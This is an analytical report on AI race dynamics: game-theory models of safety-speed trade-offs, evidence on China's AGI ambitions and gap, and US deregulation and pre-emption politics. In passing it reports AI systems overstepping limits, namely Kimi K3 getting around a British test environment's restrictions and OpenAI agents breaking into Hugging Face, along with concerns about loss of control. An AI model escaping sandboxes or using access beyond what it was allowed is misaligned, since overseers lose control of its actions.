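| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak will take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't be very cautious without endangering its lead. Extra teams usually increase the danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

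*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model that also supports having fewer developers. In the model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. But removing competition would not remove every reason to hurry. The paper separates the effect of competition from those of impatience and of the danger a developer imposes on others. A company with no rivals could still take too much risk, since it doesn't bear all of the harm from a catastrophe.

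### Races between states

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied similar reasoning to countries. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the first country to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates at the expense of safety. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

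(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and otherwise in a trust game. The left side is the extra prize that a country can expect from accelerating alone.

In a version with many rounds, the timeline also matters. Suppose a country would make a net gain of 1 from having accelerated alone if AGI arrived this round, but would earn 0.5 more by being careful in every round without AGI. It does better by staying careful if AGI is on average ten rounds away, but by accelerating if AGI is on average two rounds away, because there are then too few rounds without AGI for the lost earnings to outweigh the gain.

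In theory, short timelines can also make a race less reckless. If accelerating earns developers more before AGI arrives, but the danger outweighs the prize once it does, a nearer date makes care easier to sustain. Companies may be closer to this case, since they make money by releasing better models sooner.

A shared danger deters a developer only if its own restraint makes the danger smaller. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe does each competitor the same harm whoever moves first, so that harm does not affect the choice between moving first and moving second. Competitors may then deploy AGI even when they expect doing so to leave them worse off. The paper's remedy is for the winner to share enough of the prize that coming first no longer matters so much.

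*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a leader and a laggard. Most of the researchers work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −*C*. They find four kinds of race, which they call worlds.

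The thresholds in the table follow from their formulas when the loser gets nothing and both states know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence.

| World | What the states do | Values of *C* in a level race | Values of *C* if the leader would win 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
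| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

In Subversion, the leader is likely to win anyway and would rather do so safely, while the laggard's only realistic hope of winning is to take a risk. In a level race, a pause can become stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers that threshold to about 0.8, because a state gains less from sprinting when it might still lose.

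These thresholds are probably too low for a real moratorium. In the model, two states that pause still get superintelligence, with no risk, and one of them wins. A real moratorium might last for decades without anyone learning how to build superintelligence safely. A state that badly wants the technology would find that less attractive than the pause in the model.

### Races in which developers can change their minds

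Teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop for good, and the danger grows as the leading firm advances. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

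If news travels slowly, or if each firm suspects that the other will never stop, both may continue until disaster is certain. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it can give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, faster detection can first eliminate the chance of an early stop, then restore it once detection is fast enough.

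Their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the fastest possible speed of AI development. While AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, it occurs at constant rate *λ*. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

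When two firms both race, their profits grow faster than if both kept pace with safety research, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *λ* is below this amount, the extra profit outweighs the danger and the firms can't sustain the slower pace. A firm whose rival races regardless gives up more by slowing down, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. If *λ* is above this second amount, a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races. If *λ* is between the two amounts, racing and slowing down are both stable.

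With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms give up less growth to keep pace with faster safety research, so they will do it at a lower level of danger. A leader may also pause until its rival catches up, since the two can then slow down together.

Armstrong's group found that information about rivals increases danger, but in the newer model secrecy does. A firm that can build better AI models in private can gain a large lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating on a slower pace more tempting. The findings differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, and can use information about rivals to work out how little safety they can get away with. When firms can react later, they can also use it to respond to a rival's sprint, and the prospect of that response discourages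 sprinting. Companies release AI models repeatedly and change their plans often, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them.

### How people play

Few researchers have tested these theories on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A player who won or tied then risked a setback. The risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

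Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Both predictions failed. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this was statistically weaker and depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move.

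The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again with new players. The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a competitor. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in most race models a catastrophe hurts everyone. The finding that people copy an opponent's risk-taking does fit a trust game, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

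*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on frontier language models playing the same game and versions of it with more than two companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did, so they are poor substitutes for human participants.

### Does racing serve the racer?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is against even the likely winner's interests. It first sets out the case for a national race, which assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing or will race. Someone who accepts all this would rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with racing alone worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0.

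The two philosophers think mutual racing deserves a 1. If racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of ability. Many safety tests are useful only if a developer can stop when a model fails them, which is hard in a race. Even perfectly obedient AI could start a war or help a dictator, and the laws and treaties that might prevent this take time to negotiate.

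Lowering that one number doesn't change anyone's best choice, however, because racing is still better whether the rival races (1 against 0) or holds back (4 against 3). The argument works only if racing while the rival holds back is worth less than mutual restraint, or if one country's restraint makes the other's more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reasons to put less value on racing when a rival does not. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate others, and such a lead is hard to keep. Rivals can train their models on the leader's outputs, and AI companies can't yet stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model. A country that is losing could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. But the philosophers remain unsure whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would.

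Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that motivate a race also make it very dangerous, because if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, the side that is behind has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list war as one of three risks, along with being overtaken and losing control of AI. They doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power over a technology that still sounds like science fiction, but they think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

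Supporters of a race reply that mutual restraint isn't possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). If he is right and the rival will race regardless, holding back is the worse choice in both the two-company game and RAND's single-round model.

A lead can also let a developer take less risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can be totally safe if *e* is 0.3, but its safety level is only a third if *e* is 0.9. This is a good argument for having a lead, but the leader benefits only if it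 uses its lead to be safer instead of racing to extend it. Describing the rival as a mortal enemy also reduces how much safety a given lead allows.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however the race goes, rather than rely entirely on winning or stopping it. This includes preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy would make a rival's victory less frightening, which corresponds to a lower *e* in the two-company game.

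### What the models assume

Most of these models have exactly one winner. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that there may be more than one if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if spying and independent discovery prevent a monopoly. A developer that soon catches up loses less by coming second, so *e* should be lower. But the danger might not end with the first AGI, because a careful winner could not stop a careless rival from building its own a few months later. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no single winner, and its firms still race when the danger is low, so ordinary profits can be enough to start a race, although a winner-take-all prize makes it worse.

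The models also rest on the assumption that safety work slows development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious competitor. The results depend heavily on how much speed a company gains by cutting safety. In the two-company game, if the only company to cut safety wins 75% of the time instead of always, the switch to a prisoner's dilemma comes at *e* ≈ 0.73 instead of 0.44. Competition gives a company no reason to neglect safety work that makes a model easier to sell, but the company may still neglect tests whose only likely result is a delay.

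*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that rivals will reduce safety to the bare minimum. Its formula assumes that each country cares only about its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The conclusion follows almost automatically because the formula gives no weight to catastrophe, so it tells us little about how governments that fear catastrophe would act.

A race also needs a finish line. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that developers reach AI supremacy after a fixed number of steps, with fewer steps if it is nearer. Real developers have no such finish line because they define AGI differently from one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that something counts as a race only if it has a defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race to have the largest economy. They take the goal of the AI race to be enough power to dominate everyone else, but nobody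 knows which model, if any, would provide that power.

This vagueness may help rivals cooperate. If two countries in a prisoner's dilemma know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to be careful in it, because the other can no longer retaliate. They then have no reason to be careful in the round before, and so on back to the start. If they don't know when the race will end, the threat of retaliation can keep both of them careful. A confident public date for AGI could weaken that threat, even if the date is wrong.

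## Is China racing to build AGI?

China's government has no declared programme to build AGI, and its published plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they are probably six to eighteen months behind the American frontier, with far less computing power. Bessent's argument holds only if China is close behind and is also determined to carry on whatever America does. The progress of Chinese companies supports only the first of these conditions.

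### What the government plans for

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan, though the plan's goal was leadership in AI generally. The government's most detailed current strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main targets concern adoption, including more than 70% uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

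AGI does appear in other official documents. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, told officials to take the development of AGI seriously. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" but sets no target or date. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so officials who use it may mean a versatile tool rather than a machine that matches people at everything.

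A state programme to build AGI would have to gather China's scarce advanced chips in a few places, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do this. In May 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, described other priorities: using AI in production and management, putting robots in factories, shops and homes, and adapting Chinese models to Chinese chips, etnet reported. A secret programme is still possible, but one big enough to compete with OpenAI would be hard to hide.

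A government can also want powerful AI without wanting AGI. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the technology contest between great powers among six threats to China, according to Trivium China (2026). He pointed to the use of AI to choose targets and support decisions in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. The AI+ Initiative could also bring China close to AGI, at least by OpenAI's definition, because a country whose AI agents did most of its paid work would have AGI even if that had not been its aim.

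### What the companies want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, which might take two, five or ten years. He said the problem was the American ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in early 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) counts Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

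In 2026 Chinese developers also began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement. In March Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed technology forum that developers could already see a practical path to it, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a report called "The Last AI Built by Humans" (*Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, CNA, 2026). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), sees self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and warns that it could make AI harder for people to oversee, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

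These ambitions are much less well funded than American ones. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising, including its share sale, at about $2 billion, while Anthropic had raised about seventy times as much by mid-2026. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

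Another obstacle, according to Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, is that Chinese teams hesitate to work on problems that may have no solution, such as long-term memory and continual learning. He said in January 2026 that they can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has shown that it works. Hassabis named much the same problems as gaps between current AI and AGI. If Hassabis is right, China might not reach AGI first, even if it is very good at catching up.

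### How far behind they are

Yao spoke at a Beijing summit, partly translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Two of the other estimates below come from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

| Who, and when | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models had trailed by 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | An index of many benchmarks |
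| Tang Jie of Zhipu, January 2026 | The gap might be widening | Opinion |
| Lin Junyang of Alibaba, January 2026 | At most a 20% chance that a Chinese company leads in three to five years | Opinion |
| Tang Jie, June 2026 | China will match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026 | Forecast |
| Trump, September 2026 | America leads by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" | Spoken, with no method given |

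Only Epoch AI's figure is a measurement, and it predates Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, said Americans had thought they were pulling further ahead until Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 came out. Tang had become more optimistic too. His June forecast implies a gap of about eight months if counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, or just over six if counted from its public release in June. These comparisons miss any stronger models that companies on either side are keeping to themselves.

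Trump gave America's lead over China as a reason not to slow down. But with a one-year lead, American companies could also pause for six months and stay ahead, unless Chinese companies sped up in the meantime. With a seven-month lead, which is Epoch AI's average, the same pause would leave them only about one month ahead.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Lin thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much as China, and said that Chinese companies needed most of theirs just to serve customers. Yao said the main bottleneck was the machines that print advanced chips, though he thought China had an advantage in electricity. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the H200 is the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. He attributed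 this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

In Greenblatt's model of AI research, a company with equally productive staff but a tenth of the computing power would work at about 35% of the speed (0.1^0.45), and one with a hundredth would work at about 13%. A company working at either speed should fall steadily further behind. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, so either computing power matters less than the model assumes or they save a great deal of work by learning from the leaders.

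### The dispute over distillation

A company can learn from a leader through distillation, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

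DeepSeek had already denied deliberately training its R1 model on outputs from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included AI-written text. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1% of the total. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter limits on selling chips to China, so it gains if people believe Chinese progress comes from copying American models. The accusation could still be true, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved any model. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same model trained with and without them.

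The race argument depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distilling American models. Companies that rely on it heavily would slow down when American ones did, while those that rely on it only a little are stronger rivals and more likely to carry on alone. It is therefore hard to argue both that China is merely copying and that it would reach AGI just as soon if America paused.

### Did the race begin as a fiction?

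Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks American companies are mostly racing each other. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, which he wrote with Kristy Loke in the second half of 2025, argues that these companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify their own race and to resist regulation. At the time, most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

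An episode from 2017 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis. According to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer's article is not independent support for the thesis, because its author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and the article draws on that paper. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a similar account of Beijing's aims. He told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do within five years for its economic, political and social goals.

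Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny that winning such a race could matter. In an earlier paper, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepted that a lead in AI might at some point become permanent. But he disagrees with Bessent about what China is trying to do.

A rival can be dangerous without aiming for AGI or using the word. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's advanced AI as a serious and growing threat to American security. Bessent says people are already using Chinese models in cyberattacks. A company that automates its own research to sell better coding tools could also reach AGI without any national plan. These are good reasons to guard against Chinese AI, but a threat from existing models is a reason for better cyber defences and does not by itself require America to build AGI first.

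The thesis is also harder to defend now than in 2025, because Chinese developers have since taken up self-improvement. Transformer warns that belief in a race may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, and some evidence supports this. American chip restrictions gave China a strong reason to build its own chips. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of America's AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. But race talk cannot explain all of China's interest in AGI. Liang's goal of building AGI dates from 2024 or earlier, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for much of the interest.

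### What Beijing says about losing control

Chinese regulators were addressing the risk of losing control of AI before the warnings of 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a safety framework from September 2024 in which they wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In guidelines issued in May 2026, they told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, and in July Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Chinese models pose this risk too, and in August Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

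On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan arguing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November.

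The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and the essay does not call for a slowdown. *Qiushi* recommends safety "red lines" and room for companies to innovate. It blames unnamed countries for damaging trust with export controls, and suggests that governments cooperate first on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a commentary on the journal's website had called loss of control a real risk but insisted that the answer was not to refuse to develop AI. The commentary blamed the incident partly on America's weak attention to safety.

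Bessent could fairly cite these texts as evidence that China does not intend to stop, but they are also evidence that Beijing is not ignoring the danger. It is harder to judge whether Beijing would accept burdensome limits. On 3 November the NDRC promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, but also transition periods for companies and continued support for open AI, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. The government has been working on a general AI law since 2023 and has not yet passed one.

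### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments have put much less in writing than American officials have said aloud. The table's information on the 2024 meeting comes from Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Its information on the September summit comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China's account of the November talks comes from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

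| Meeting | In writing from both governments | From one side, or only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | People must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | White House, in writing: both sides will say "super intelligence" |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing specific on AI | China, in writing: the two should coordinate so that AI stays under human control. Trump, spoken: they agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent, spoken: people must be involved in military decisions made with AI |

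If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement because it covers every major military operation, not just nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report of the talks, carried by Global Times, does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

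Even a detailed version of the understanding would not limit how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

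## How has the race argument shaped law and policy?

Fear of losing to China has influenced American AI policy since early 2025, but it has not always led to lighter rules. The White House has cited it to justify cutting regulation. In Congress, supporters of pre-emption (a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules) have also cited it, so far with little success. Both sides in the dispute over chip exports appeal to it. In 2026 the federal government began to take a larger part in the release of new models, and some people who expect powerful AI soon asked for much stricter rules.

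### What the companies asked for

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI and signed a new one that made American "dominance" in AI official policy. His staff then asked the public for advice on a plan to achieve it.

OpenAI (2025) focused its answer on China. It told the White House that American companies were approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030. It argued that burdensome state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share information about their models with the federal government in return for protection from state rules on frontier models. It gave California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of such rules. In a footnote, it acknowledged that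 pre-empting state laws would require an act of Congress.

OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its ability to train models on copyrighted works. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use such works freely and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". But Congress could let companies train on copyrighted works and still make them pay the authors, which would cost OpenAI money without cutting off its access to the data.

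In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also asked for pre-emption of state laws on frontier models and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Google argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

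Anthropic also wrote about keeping America's lead, but it asked for more government testing and tighter limits on chip exports. It thought the law should eventually require developers to test their models for critical national security risks, if there was evidence that AI posed them.

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The table compares the companies' requests with the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

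| Subject | What the companies requested | What the White House planned |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI and Google: pre-emption for frontier models | No pre-emption, but less federal AI funding for states whose rules might make it less effective |
| Government testing | Anthropic: keep the AI Safety Institute, which tests models. OpenAI: voluntary testing through a single federal office | Tests of frontier models by the renamed institute, in partnership with developers |
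| Chip exports | Anthropic: tighter limits. OpenAI: no caps for friendly countries. Google: lighter burdens on cloud companies | Stronger enforcement, location checks on chips and new controls on chipmaking components |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google: protect training on copyrighted works | Nothing |
| Electricity | Anthropic: 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027. OpenAI and Google: faster permits and more transmission lines | Faster permits and a stronger grid |
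| Government's own use of AI | All three: faster purchasing | Faster adoption |

The companies did best on electricity and government purchasing, where they all wanted much the same thing. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched the company's own. But the companies may not have persuaded anyone, because Trump had committed himself to dominance and deregulation before they wrote. OpenAI printed a sentence from his order at the top of its submission. The companies may have chosen an argument they knew officials already accepted.

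Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) concluded that the plan let industry move as fast as it liked in the name of global competition. This fairly describes the plan's section on regulation, where the White House also promised to review whether the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against companies "unduly" burdened AI. But the plan also called for research on controlling AI and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders placed by federally funded laboratories.

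### The attempts to override state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill 215 to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the ban's supporters warned America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The House never voted on the ban separately, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

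In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who had argued that America should beat China by out-innovating it rather than burdening developers with "European-style regulations", led the effort to keep the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him but then turned against it, saying it could let technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition. Trump signed the bill without the ban on 4 July, as PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported.

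The action plan's funding condition came three weeks later. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump’s AI Action Plan* called it a "soft moratorium" on state laws. Its effect depends on which state laws federal agencies consider burdensome, because the White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones.

Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. The order described America as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to override those laws.

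Meanwhile, states continued to legislate, and California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier developers. The race argument persuaded the president and many Republicans in Congress, but it did not overcome other Republicans' concerns about child safety and states' rights.

### The case for light rules

A developer that sells one model nationwide may have to satisfy fifty sets of state rules, which is harder for a small company with fewer lawyers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025), the group's policy chief, Neil Bradley, complained of "conflicting state-level laws". States had more than 781 AI bills pending in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). That number exaggerates the burden, since most state bills never become law.

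A better argument for light rules is that lawmakers may not know what to regulate. Amodei now wants binding rules, but he says Anthropic did not ask for them in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. An early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, which could help lawmakers write better rules later.

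Neither argument depends on China. The race argument adds the claim that delay itself endangers national security, which makes even a modest burden on developers look unacceptable.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters treat each month of extra speed as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. They expect to win the race and write the rules afterwards. Abiri thinks this makes sense only if a lead lasts, if regulation slows developers enough to matter, and if winning without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions.

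On the first point, he cites how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Researchers change jobs, developers publish models that anyone can download, and the cost of matching an existing model falls fast.

But a follower can match each of the leader's models and still never take the lead. Epoch AI's estimate of an average seven-month gap since 2023 suggests this is roughly what has happened. America may keep its lead as long as its companies keep improving their models. This still undermines the idea of winning first and writing rules afterwards, because a country that must keep improving its models to stay ahead never reaches a point where it can safely stop.

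Supporters of a race can answer that recursive self-improvement might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. Abiri replies that countries gained from early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology, but the comparison is limited because neither technology could improve itself. He argues more convincingly that a country cannot keep such a lead if others can copy or steal its models.

On the second assumption, Abiri collects cases in which regulation did little harm or helped. Britain's financial regulator cut its average approval time for new products by 40% for companies in a supervised testing scheme. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks'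 costs by over $50 billion a year.

These cases come from other industries. A 9.9-month review would more than erase America's average lead if Chinese developers faced no such delay, but they do face some. Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. This is good evidence that China is not a lawless competitor, but it also shows that safety reviews can slow companies down considerably. The length of the delay depends on the rule, since publishing test results takes much less time than waiting for a licence.

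Abiri's case against the third assumption is his strongest. Without rules on security and testing, a country may develop dangerous AI that its enemies then obtain. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, and hackers stole internal details of OpenAI's technology the same year. Abiri expects unregulated AI to help with propaganda and cyberattacks first, then with biological weapons, and eventually to escape human control. He does not show that every AI rule improves security, though. A rule about hiring software, for example, would not stop a spy from stealing a model.

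The deregulation is "mutually assured" because each country that loosens its rules gives the other a reason to do the same. Abiri sees a weaker form of this in Beijing, where regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI in July 2023 but kept security assessments and political censorship. He concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its leaders deliberate in private.

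Abiri also makes the American companies look more alike than they are. He presents Anthropic's request to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as a plea for regulatory relief. But in Anthropic's submission, the sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and is about the government's own use of AI.

### Chip exports

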